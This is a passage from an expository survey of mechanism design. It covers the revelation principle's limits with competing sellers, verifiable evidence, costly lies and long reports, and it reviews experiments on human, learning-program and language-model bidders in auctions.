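3. Buyer 2 thinks Up is more likely, and so prefers Left in both states. In state 2, Left gives buyer 2 a payoff of 4.5, while Right gives 3.8 on average. Seller 2 then gets 6 in state 2.

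Attar and colleagues prove that with private signals, seller 2 can guarantee an average of at least 5 + 1/6, whatever mechanism seller 1 uses. Telling both informed buyers would not work, because seller 1 could then use each buyer's report to check the other's. They suggest that auctioneers may similarly gain by disclosing a reserve price to only some bidders, as some auctioneers have begun to do.

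Private signals can also support outcomes that even Epstein and Peters's universal mechanisms cannot. A seller can split information about its decision between two buyers so that neither learns anything alone, but a second seller can infer the decision from both buyers' reports. The sellers can then coordinate without revealing too much to either buyer.

For two or more buyers, Attar and colleagues prove a new revelation principle that allows sellers to send private signals. Each seller sends these signals and asks every buyer for their type and the signals they received from the other sellers. In equilibrium, the buyers answer truthfully and the sellers do not randomize over mechanisms. Further rounds of communication add no new outcomes. With one buyer, private signals have no use, but some outcomes are possible only if sellers reveal their menus gradually.

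### When asking for valuations is enough

An economist looking for one equilibrium can often consider only direct mechanisms. If the other sellers do not randomize, their offers are fixed, and a buyer's best choice among them depends only on the buyer's type. By the ordinary revelation principle, a seller then cannot earn more from a complicated mechanism than from the best direct one. Peters (2000) proves a result of this kind for settings without private information in *Negotiation and Take it or Leave it in Common Agency*. He later wrote that equilibria in simple direct mechanisms typically survive when sellers can use richer ones.

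According to *Common Agency games with separable preferences* (Attar, Majumdar and colleagues, 2003), direct mechanisms capture every equilibrium in which no one randomizes if the buyer ranks one seller's offers in the same order whatever the other sellers provide. The example with X, Y and Z violates this condition, because the buyer prefers Y to Z from seller 1 when seller 2 supplies Y, but Z to Y when seller 2 supplies X. If the ranking were fixed, the buyer could not punish one seller by changing what they choose from the other. The condition rarely holds for close competitors, since someone who has bought one camera usually has little use for a second.

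Direct mechanisms can miss important outcomes. In the camera example, the shops would compete the price down to 50 if they asked only for valuations, but price matching keeps it at 80. Peters concludes that many sellers and easy entry do not guarantee a competitive outcome.

Peters's own work goes further by letting contracts refer to one another. For example, a firm can publish a contract to cooperate if the other firm publishes the same contract, and not otherwise. If both publish it, neither gains by changing it. He shows that with such contracts, competing players can achieve any outcome that a single designer could achieve while satisfying everyone's incentive and participation constraints. Reports of valuations are then enough again, but the theory no longer predicts which outcome will occur. Peters suggests that economists instead study the full range of possible outcomes, for instance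 to estimate how much buyers could lose if sellers colluded.

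## Claims that need proof, cost money or take too long to state

In the sales described so far, a buyer with a value of 30 could claim a value of 80 as easily as tell the truth. The proof of the revelation principle relies on this freedom, so it can fail if some agents cannot send the messages that others can, or if a false claim costs money. An agent's report may also be too long to finish.

### A grant that depends on exaggeration

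A foundation offers a grant to firms that are small, medium or large. Every firm wants the grant, but the foundation wants only medium and large firms to have it. Firms must back up their claims, which limits how much they can exaggerate. A small firm can claim to be small or medium, a medium firm can claim to be medium or large, and a large firm can claim only to be large. The example has the same structure as one in Green and Laffont's *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (1986), the first study of agents whose possible claims depend on their type.

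| Who gets the grant | Small firm | Medium firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that present as large | No grant | Grant, by claiming to be large | Grant |
| Firms that present as medium or large | Grant, by claiming to be medium | Grant | Grant |

The first rule gives the foundation exactly what it wants, although every medium firm overstates its size. No truthful rule can achieve the same result, because it would have to give the grant to firms that say they are medium, and small firms can say that too.

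Under the truthful version of the first rule, the foundation would treat a firm that reports "medium" as if it had presented as large. A small firm could then report "medium" and be treated as large, even though it could never have passed as large itself.

Green and Laffont found the condition that prevents this. Let M(t) be the set of types that type t can claim to be, including t itself. The nested range condition requires that

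if s is in M(t), then every member of M(s) is also in M(t).

The condition requires that if one type can pass as a second and the second can pass as a third, the first can pass as the third. Truthful mechanisms are then enough whatever the designer wants and whatever the agents prefer. Without the condition, there is at least one problem in which they are not enough. The grant example violates the condition because a small firm can pass as medium and a medium firm as large, but a small firm cannot pass as large. The condition would hold if firms could hide employees but not invent them, since a large firm could then pass as any size and a medium firm as medium or small.

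Payments can make honest reporting possible in the grant example, though the rule that relies on exaggeration needs none. Small firms must end up at least as well off as medium ones, or they will claim to be medium. If the grant is worth 10 to every firm, the foundation can either pay 10 to each firm that admits to being small or charge the winners 10, which makes the grant worthless to them.

The general condition for payments is easy to get wrong. In *A response to “Mechanism Design with Partial Verification and Revelation Principle”* (2011), Auletta, Penna and colleagues acknowledged an error that Lan Yu had found in their version. Yu's condition is that if every type in a group can reach every other through a chain of possible claims, all the types in that group must be able to make the same claims. The grant example meets this condition because no chain leads from medium back to small.

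Without the revelation principle, the designer also has a much harder search. The foundation has to choose which claims will win the grant, and with three sizes there are only eight possible sets of winning claims, but with 50 there are more than 10¹⁵. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proves that finding the best mechanism is then NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. This holds even when there are only two outcomes and all types have the same preferences, as they do here.

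### Stating a type and showing documents

Suppose firms support their claims with documents. Small firms hold documents A and B, medium firms hold B and C, and large firms hold only C. If each firm may attach one document, the foundation can give the grant to anyone who attaches C. If firms may attach everything they have, a medium firm can attach both B and C, which no other type can do. Firms can then state their size honestly and attach all their documents, and the foundation still gives the grant to those with C.

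Bull and Watson (2002), in *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design*, generalized this idea. A type has maximal evidence if it can present some evidence such that any other type able to present it could also present everything else the first type can. Evidence is normal if every type has maximal evidence. The designer then needs to consider only mechanisms in which agents honestly report their types and present their maximal evidence. Evidence is normal whenever agents may submit any combination of their documents. But when a firm may attach only one document, a medium firm has no maximal evidence, because small firms also hold B but not C, and large firms also hold C but not B. Deneckere and Severinov (2008), in *Mechanism design with partial state verifiability*, prove a similar result, which they call an Extended Revelation Principle.

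Even then, firms can report their size truthfully. The foundation asks each firm for its size and then tells it which document to send. Medium firms must send C, which a small firm claiming to be medium could not do. Strausz (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, treats the required document as part of the outcome, so a medium firm's result is "the grant, on presenting C". With this definition, the revelation principle holds for any structure of evidence. But the designer still has to work out which document each type should send, which is the hard part of the search. Kephart (2017), in *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, therefore considers this form of the principle of little use to a designer.

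Strausz's method also requires the designer to be able to refuse documents. Suppose two types want opposite outcomes, and the designer wants to give each the one it likes less. Each type has a document the other lacks, and both have a third document. If the designer must accept the third document, one type will prefer whatever outcome is attached to it and will send it. The designer can prevent this by refusing the document or fining anyone who uses it. Strausz notes that insisting on particular evidence may be too coercive in some settings, since many legal systems recognize a right to remain silent.

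With two agents, the order in which they speak can matter. Bull and Watson give an abstract example that works like a small lawsuit. A plaintiff claims the defendant owes her a dollar, either from January or from February. Both know the truth, which may be that there is no debt. A defendant who owes nothing has one document that disproves a January debt and another that disproves a February debt, but can show only one. A defendant who owes the money has only the document that disproves a debt from the other month.

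If the plaintiff speaks first, the defendant can choose the document that refutes her claim, so she has no reason to invent a debt. If both must act at the same time, the court cannot always get the right result. Suppose the plaintiff falsely claims a January debt, while the defendant denies any debt and shows the document that rules out February. The court would see the same thing if the January debt were real and the defendant were denying it. It must reject the claim to deter the plaintiff from lying in the first case, but accept it to deter the defendant from lying in the second.

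Bull and Watson prove that three stages are always enough. The agents privately report their types, the designer privately sends each a message, and the agents then present their evidence. One stage is enough if the evidence is normal. Deneckere and Severinov show that games in which agents reveal their evidence gradually can achieve more when the designer has no outcome bad enough to punish an agent with. They see this as a foundation for a theory of debate.

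Evidence can also help the designer by ruling out lies. In Myerson's mediation example, splitting the difference failed because a seller with value 0 could claim 80 and a buyer with value 100 could claim 20. If neither could support the false claim with evidence, both would report truthfully and every worthwhile trade would take place. *Mechanisms with Evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2019) identifies a class of problems in which evidence lets a designer who cannot commit to the rules do as well as one who can.

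### Lies that cost something

Many false claims are possible but expensive. In Kephart's example, a seller has a crate of produce that is fresh, decent or rotten. A sale is worth 20 to the seller whatever the quality. The buyer wants the crate unless it is rotten, but can judge only by appearance. With dyes and scents, the seller can make rotten produce look decent for 10, decent produce look fresh for 10, and rotten produce look fresh for 30.

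If the buyer accepts everything that looks fresh or decent, a seller with a rotten crate spends 10 on dye and gains 10. If the buyer accepts only what looks fresh, a seller with a decent crate spends 10 on dye, and a seller with a rotten one gives up. The buyer then gets the right crates, but the money spent on dye is wasted.

A buyer who can adjust the price can avoid this waste by accepting undyed decent crates for 10 less. The seller of a decent crate still gains 10, and disguising a rotten crate as decent now earns 20 − 10 − 10 = 0. To see when this works in general, let c(a, b) be the cost to type a of passing as type b, and suppose that honest reports are free. In the original mechanism, type b passes as x. In the truthful version, b reports honestly and the designer reduces b's payment by c(b, x), the cost that b no longer has to bear. Type a could previously have obtained b's result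 by passing as x, at a cost of c(a, x). Now a can obtain it by passing as b, at a cost of c(a, b) and with the smaller payment. The new lie is no more attractive than the old one if

c(a, x) ≤ c(a, b) + c(b, x).

So passing as x directly must never cost more than going by way of b. Kephart proves that truthful mechanisms can match every other mechanism's decisions and leave every type equally well off exactly when this triangle inequality holds for all types. The costs in the produce example violate it, because 30 is more than 10 + 10. The price cut happens to be enough in this sale, but violations can matter even when the designer may use money.

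In another of Kephart's examples, a city stocks food banks in four districts and wants every resident to be equally well off. It would like to give protein to people in the West and fiber to people in the North, but northerners value protein at 9, compared with 3 for westerners, and traveling to the West costs them 2. If the western food bank offers protein, northerners gain 7 by going there and 3 by staying at home. So the city puts the protein in the South and adds a payment of 2. The trip south costs westerners 2 and northerners 8, so westerners end up with 3, and northerners have no reason to go because they would also get 3, the same as at home. This plan scores 35 on the city's scale, while the best plan in which everyone stays in their own district scores 30.

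The condition is stricter if the designer cannot adjust payments at all. Whenever b can pass as x at any finite cost, passing as b must cost a at least as much as passing as x. If every lie is either free or impossible, this is the nested range condition. Kephart and Conitzer (2021) later published these results under the title of Kephart's thesis and also covered agents who send signals that do not correspond to types, such as years of education.

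A computer can check the conditions quickly, because each involves only a few types at a time. With 100 types, the triangle inequality takes about a million comparisons. When the general condition fails, it is much harder to find out whether truthful mechanisms are enough for one particular goal. Checking whether a truthful mechanism achieves the goal is easy. But if none does, the designer has to find out whether a mechanism that relies on agents lying could, and Kephart shows that this is as hard as searching for a mechanism.

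As with documents, the designer can first ask the agent to state a type in words and then recommend how to present it. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) shows that Myerson's 1982 version of the revelation principle, which allows for hidden actions, covers costly misreports in this way. When evidence is expensive, asking everyone for all of it is less attractive because an honest agent may prefer not to participate.

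### Reports that take too long

Even when lying is free, a truthful report can be very long. In an auction of m different goods, a bidder may value each combination differently, so a complete report contains 2ᵐ − 1 numbers. That is 1,023 numbers for 10 goods and more than a billion for 30, which would take 34 years to write down at one number a second.

Conitzer and Sandholm (2004), in *Computational criticisms of the revelation principle*, showed that a mechanism with several steps can reduce communication from exponential to linear. For example, suppose a supplier can deliver only one combination of 30 goods, and only the supplier knows which. A buyer has a separate value for every combination. In a direct mechanism, both report their types at once, so the buyer has to list about a billion values. If the supplier goes first, it can identify the combination with 30 yes-or-no answers, and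 the buyer then states only one value. The two procedures are equivalent under the revelation principle, which ignores how much the participants have to communicate.

After receiving all the values, the seller still has to find the best way to divide the goods, which is also NP-hard in general. Using a faster method that can miss the best division can make lying profitable. Suppose a seller of two paintings accepts the highest bid first and then any other bid that is still possible. One bidder offers 10 for the pair, a second offers 8 for the first painting, and a third offers 8 for the second painting. The seller accepts the bid for the pair, although selling the paintings separately would create a total value of 16. If the second bidder claims 11 instead, she and the third bidder each get a painting. The pivotal mechanism charges her the loss she causes the others, who would have had 10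 without her and now have 8, so she pays 2 and gains 6 by lying. If the seller had found the best division, she would have won with an honest bid and also paid 2.

Conitzer and Sandholm question the focus on truthful mechanisms. They construct a setting in which the designer must solve an NP-complete problem to run the best truthful mechanism. In an alternative mechanism that does not rely on honesty, one of the agents has an incentive to solve the problem instead. The designer does as well as under the truthful mechanism if the agent succeeds, and strictly better if the problem is too hard for the agent. A designer who runs the truthful mechanism but fails to solve the problem does worse.

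In *The Communication Cost of Selfishness* (2009), Ronald Fadel and Ilya Segal measured how many more bits people must exchange when a procedure has to give them a reason to be honest. Some of the extra bits are needed to calculate payments. If two bidders have values of 90 and 10, asking whether each value is above 50 is enough to find the higher one, but a second-price auction also requires the 10 to set the price.

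Bayesian incentive compatibility (BIC) can also require extra communication because some information has to stay hidden. In the supplier example, asking the buyer about only the available combination reveals which one it is. If honesty is best for the buyer only on average over the combinations that might be available, the buyer has to report on all of them before learning which one is.

The extra communication is at most exponential. In a conversation of b bits, there are at most 2ᵇ − 1 points at which somebody might speak. Each agent can privately tell the designer in advance what they would say at each of their points, and the designer can then work out how the conversation would go without revealing anything. A conversation of 10 bits becomes at most 1,023 bits. Fadel and Segal proved that BIC sometimes requires an exponential increase.

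Ex post incentive compatibility requires honesty to be each agent's best choice whatever the others' types are, as long as the others are honest. Aviad Rubinstein and four co-authors proved in 2021 that this requirement can exponentially increase the communication needed, even with two agents, which settled an open question. They also found cases in which requiring dominant strategies causes a further exponential increase. With private values, the ex post and dominant-strategy requirements are the same in a direct mechanism, where everyone reports at once. They can differ when agents take turns communicating, because what one agent says can change what another says later.

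## Bidders who do not play the equilibrium

Designers usually assume that agents will play the intended equilibrium. The equilibrium should be easiest to play in a sealed-bid second-price auction with private values, because bidding one's value is a dominant strategy and bidders need no beliefs about their rivals. Economists have run this auction in laboratories since the 1980s, and most bids exceed the bidder's value.

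### Bidding above one's value

Suppose a prize is worth 10 dollars to a bidder who is thinking of bidding 11 instead of 10. If the highest rival bid is 8, either bid wins and the bidder pays 8. If it is 12, both bids lose. The extra dollar changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between 10 and 11, and then the bidder wins but pays more than the prize is worth.

*Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values* (Levin, Kagel and Harstad, 1987) compared second-price auctions with open ascending auctions, also called English auctions. Prices in the English auctions matched the theoretical prediction after a short learning period, but prices in the second-price auctions stayed above it.

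In *Independent Private Value Auctions*, Kagel and Levin (1993) ran second-price auctions among business and economics students at the University of Houston, with values drawn uniformly between $0 and $28.30. With five bidders, 67 percent of bids were above the bidder's value, 27 percent were within five cents of it, and 6 percent were below. With ten bidders, 58 percent were above. Bidders tended to add a similar amount whether their value was high or low. Some earlier experiments reported truthful bidding, but they did not allow bids above value.

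Kagel and Levin give two reasons for the overbidding. People do not naturally ask what they gain from a higher bid in the cases where it changes the result. Overbidding also rarely led to a loss. Winners lost money only about a quarter of the time, and an overbidder who won and made a profit could believe that the high bid had helped. Only 2 of 21 subjects settled on their true value for the last five or more rounds. In an English auction, someone who wins by staying in past their value always loses money, and bidders soon stop doing it. This contrast makes it hard to attribute the overbidding to the pleasure of winning, unless people enjoy winning more when the bids are sealed.

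### When honesty is obvious

Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, turned the difference between the two auctions into a definition. "Strategy-proof" is another name for dominant-strategy incentive compatible (DSIC). Take an honest strategy and any deviation from it, and find the first point at which the two call for different actions. Honesty is obviously dominant if, at every such point,

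the worst result that could follow from honesty ≥ the best result that could follow from the deviation.

A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if every agent has an obviously dominant strategy.

In an ascending auction, staying in until the price reaches one's value is obviously dominant. If a bidder's value is 10 and the price is 7, quitting yields zero, while staying in until 10 yields zero at worst. If the price is 11, quitting yields zero and staying in cannot yield more. Honest bidding is not obviously dominant in a second-price sealed-bid auction, because an honest bid of 10 might lose and yield zero, while a bid of 11 might win at a price of 2 and yield 8. To see that 10 is still the better bid, the bidder has to compare the two bids for each possible rival bid. Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when someone who cannot reason case by case in this way can still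 recognize it as dominant.

His experiment put 144 students at Ohio State University into 36 groups of four. Half the groups played ten rounds of a sealed-bid second-price auction and half played ten rounds of an ascending clock auction. All the groups then played ten rounds of an unfamiliar variant, in which the highest bidder won only by beating the second-highest bid by a random amount of up to 3 dollars, and paid the second-highest bid plus that amount. The table shows the average distance, in dollars, between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value, which would be zero if everyone bid their true value.

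| Auction and rounds | Sealed bids | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, rounds 1 to 5 | 8.04 | 3.19 |
| Standard, rounds 6 to 10 | 4.99 | 1.77 |
| Unfamiliar variant, rounds 1 to 5 | 3.99 | 1.83 |
| Unfamiliar variant, rounds 6 to 10 | 3.69 | 1.29 |

These errors are large, since an honest winner would expect a profit of only about 4 dollars.

Li found the same pattern without an auction. Four people divided four cash prizes, choosing in order of a random priority score. When they took turns picking a prize, 7 percent of games ended differently than they would have under honest play. When they submitted ranked lists and a computer picked for them in the same order, 36 percent did, although everyone could see what each prize was worth. In a one-shot version with 404 new subjects and stakes twelve times as high, the figures were 8 percent with turns and 40 percent with lists.

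The revelation principle treats an ascending auction as equivalent to its direct version, a sealed second-price auction, and taking turns choosing as equivalent to its direct version, a ranked list. In both cases, participants made many more mistakes when a single report replaced the sequence of simple choices.

It is less clear which feature of the clock helps. Researchers in Berlin repeated Li's auctions and added intermediate versions, including one in which bidders submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock carry them out. After the first few rounds, watching the clock accounted for about half of the improvement over ordinary sealed bids, and seeing how many rivals remained accounted for almost 40 percent. Deciding live at each price, which makes honesty obvious in Li's sense, added only 12 percent, which was not statistically significant. In the very first rounds, though, the live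 formats did clearly better. The gap between equivalent auctions is well established, but Li's explanation covers only part of it.

### Simple guesses about the other side

In a second-price auction, bidders make mistakes even though they need not think about one another. When a trader's best offer depends on the other side's offers, a wrong guess about those offers is another source of error. Crawford's *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (2015) studies mechanism design when traders respond sensibly to a naive guess. In his model, a level-1 trader thinks the other side names a price at random, with every possible price equally likely. A level-2 trader thinks the other side is at level 1, and so on. Experiments on how people play unfamiliar games find mostly levels 1, 2 and 3. Crawford and Nagore Iriberri showed in 2007 that the same kind of model accounts for overbidding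 when people first play the classic laboratory auctions.

Crawford applies this to the split-the-difference game from the section on bilateral trade, where the traders deal at the midpoint of their two prices and both values are uniform between 0 and 1. The buyer's best offer b balances the same two effects as before, but a level-1 buyer expects asking prices to start at 0 instead of 1/4, so the condition becomes v₂ − b = b/2, which gives b = (2/3)v₂. By the same reasoning, level-1 sellers ask for prices between 1/3 and 1. A level-2 buyer expects those prices, so the condition becomes v₂ − b = (b − 1/3)/2.

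| Both traders are | Buyer offers | Seller asks | Gap in values needed for trade | Chance of trade | Expected gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | (2/3)v₂ | (2/3)v₁ + 1/3 | 1/2 | 12.5% | 0.083 |
| In equilibrium | (2/3)v₂ + 1/12 | (2/3)v₁ + 1/4 | 1/4 | 28% | 0.141 |
| Level 2 | (2/3)v₂ + 1/9 | (2/3)v₁ + 2/9 | 1/6 | 35% | about 0.15 |

Level-1 traders are too optimistic about the other side and hold out for too much. Level-2 traders expect a tough opponent and offer more generous terms. Their expected gains from trade exceed 0.141, which Myerson and Satterthwaite proved is the most that equilibrium traders can achieve.

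Suppose a mediator tries to build a truthful version of the game for two level-1 traders. Following the proof of the revelation principle, the mediator asks for their values and enters the offers they would have made. A level-1 buyer now guesses that the seller's report, rather than the seller's price, is random. The mediator turns random reports into asking prices between 1/3 and 1, so the buyer wants the mediator to enter (2/3)v₂ + 1/9, which requires reporting v₂ + 1/6. A buyer with value 0.6 expects a gain of 0.036 from reporting 0.77 and 0.022 from reporting honestly. The proof assumes that beliefs about the other side carry over from the old game to the new one, but here they do not, because the traders must guess about reports instead of offers. Crawford calls this a menu effect.

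Myerson and Satterthwaite's direct mechanism, in which trade happens when the buyer's reported value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4, makes honesty best for traders at every level above zero. A level-1 trader guesses that reports are uniform, as honest reports are when values are uniform. A level-2 trader then correctly expects honesty. Trade happens 28 percent of the time, so replacing the split-the-difference game with this mechanism helps level-1 traders and hurts level-2 traders. Crawford proves that in the uniform case, no mechanism that level-2 traders willingly join and answer truthfully does better than this one. A designer who faces level-2 traders should therefore keep the split-the-difference game, in which they shade their offers.

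A designer can also adapt a non-truthful game to level-1 traders. If the designer allows only prices between 1/4 and 3/4, and traders think every allowed price is equally likely, they make the equilibrium offers. Crawford's calculations suggest that tighter limits would do even better, though he knows of no evidence on whether people treat all allowed prices as equally likely.

These gains depend on the designer knowing how traders think. When traders reason at different levels, Crawford finds no simple rule for the best design. His mechanisms also depend as much on the distribution of values as the standard ones do. The model describes how people respond to a new game, so its predictions are least reliable where traders have had time to learn.

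Preferences can also depend on the menu. Someone may choose differently from a long list than from a short one, even if they would never pick the added items. A direct mechanism drops messages that nobody sends, so it can change what such a person chooses. Rene Saran studied the consequences for the revelation principle in 2011.

### Programs that bid for people

Many advertisers tell a program what a click is worth to them and let it bid in thousands of auctions. This looks like the direct mechanism in the proof of the revelation principle, where the seller asks each bidder for a value and enters the bid for them. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, asked whether users should report their true values to their programs.

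Some bidders use programs that learn by trial and error. A program's regret is how much more it would have earned by repeating the best single bid in every auction. A regret-minimizing program drives its average regret per auction toward zero. A standard method, multiplicative weights, starts with equal weights on all possible bids and raises the weights of those that would have done well.

Suppose two learning programs bid against each other repeatedly in a second-price auction, the first for a user whose value is 1 and the second for a user whose value is 0.5. The first program soon learns to bid above 0.5 and wins every time. The second then earns zero whatever it bids, so it never learns that 0.5 is a better bid than 0.1. Its bids stay scattered between 0 and 0.5, and the winner pays about 0.27 on average instead of 0.5.

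A user with value 0.4 who faces a rival with value 0.5 can profit by lying to the program that bids for them. If both report honestly, the user always loses the auction. If the user reports a value of 1, their program wins every time at an average price of about 0.27, for a profit of 0.13 per auction. The lie is profitable only because it changes how the rival's program bids. When the user honestly reports 0.4, the rival's bids settle between 0.4 and 0.5, and winning at those prices would lose money. The proof of the revelation principle holds the other agents' strategies fixed while one agent considers lying, but here the other program's bids depend on the lie.

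In a first-price auction, users have no such reason to lie. The high-value user's program lowers its bid whenever it can win for less. If the bid falls below the rival's value, the rival's program can win at a profit and learns to bid higher. The price therefore settles near the lower of the two reported values, so users effectively face a second-price auction. Kolumbus and Nisan prove this for two programs that rarely choose bids with poor past results, provided the long-run pattern of bids settles. The pattern did settle in their simulations with multiplicative weights.

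People who bid for themselves should be honest in a second-price auction and shade their bids in a first-price one. People who bid through these programs should instead report their values honestly in the first-price auction, and may gain by lying in the second-price one. This result assumes two bidders with fixed values, and Kolumbus and Nisan expect the seller's loss to shrink when many advertisers compete. Other researchers found that the programs reach honest bidding if they all first bid at random for long enough. First-price bidding also doesn't protect the seller in every setting. When two advertisers with equal values compete for two positions on a page and each pays their own bid, they keep 89 percent of the total value if they choose their reports strategically, compared with 67 percent in the ordinary equilibrium.

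Users could also have their programs pay one another. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) shows that in a second-price auction, the user with the highest value can gain by offering the other programs a small payment designed so that they learn to bid zero.

Bidders that run on language models can read the rules, so they do not need thousands of rounds. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, had three copies of a model bid against one another, with values spread evenly between 0 and 49 dollars. The table gives the average bid minus the bidder's value.

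| Model | Sealed second-price auction | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

The clock helped every model tested, even though it did not show when rivals dropped out. Zhu and colleagues chose these older models because they still made enough mistakes to study. More capable models were already close to honest bidding.

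Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, compared models with people. People mostly bid too much in second-price auctions, while most models that made errors bid too little. Even so, three large models without extended reasoning matched people in which auctions produced larger errors. Errors were larger in first-price auctions than in second-price ones, and clocks reduced them. A reasoning model, GPT-5-mini, bid almost exactly at the equilibrium. The equilibrium assumption may therefore suit capable models better than people, at least in a single auction with clear rules. These tests do not cover the problem that Kolumbus and Nisan found, which comes from programs adapting to each other over many rounds.

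### Experience, advice and simpler rules

Experience reduces bidding errors but does not eliminate them. In Li's sealed-bid auctions, the average error fell from 8.04 in the first five rounds to 4.99 in the next five, still above the 3.19 of people new to the clock auction. *Efficiency in Second-Price Auctions*, a new analysis of Kagel and Levin's data, finds that as bidders gained experience, overbidding stayed as common but its size varied less from bidder to bidder. As a result, the prize more often went to the person who valued it most. If everyone bids 2 dollars above their value, the person with the highest value still wins but pays 2 dollars too much. Crawford points out that experience also can't help when a mechanism is new and has to work the first time.

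Li doubts that it is enough for a designer to tell people that honesty is best, since people who do not understand a mechanism have reason to distrust such claims, and some have been false. According to *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024), Google wrongly implied that its advertising auction made honest bidding best, apparently by mistake. Such advice is even weaker when a mechanism is only Bayesian incentive compatible, because the designer can promise only that honesty is best if the others are honest and the prior is right.

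Explaining why honesty is safe may work better than asserting it. Zhu and colleagues tried this on language models that ranked schools under a rule that makes honest ranking a dominant strategy. A short note explaining that a rejection only moves the application on to the next choice cut the average error from 4.2 to 0.2 percent. Laying out the possible payoffs roughly halved errors in both auctions and school rankings. Prompts to think about what rivals might do or believe made play worse overall. People may not respond in the same way.

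The evidence is strongest for simpler rules, but they are not always available. Li proves that in a class of problems that includes selling one good, every obviously strategy-proof mechanism is essentially a kind of clock auction. He also proves that no obviously strategy-proof mechanism can carry out top trading cycles, a standard method for three or more people to swap goods they own. For several goods that are substitutes, a simple mechanism can still achieve at least half of the first-best total value on average if bidders' types are independent. The definition of obvious strategy-proofness also does not cover every kind of difficulty. For example, every question in a multiple-choice mathematics quiz has an obviously dominant answer, however hard it is to find. Li considers the requirement too strict when the bidders are expert strategists and a trusted third party audits the rules.
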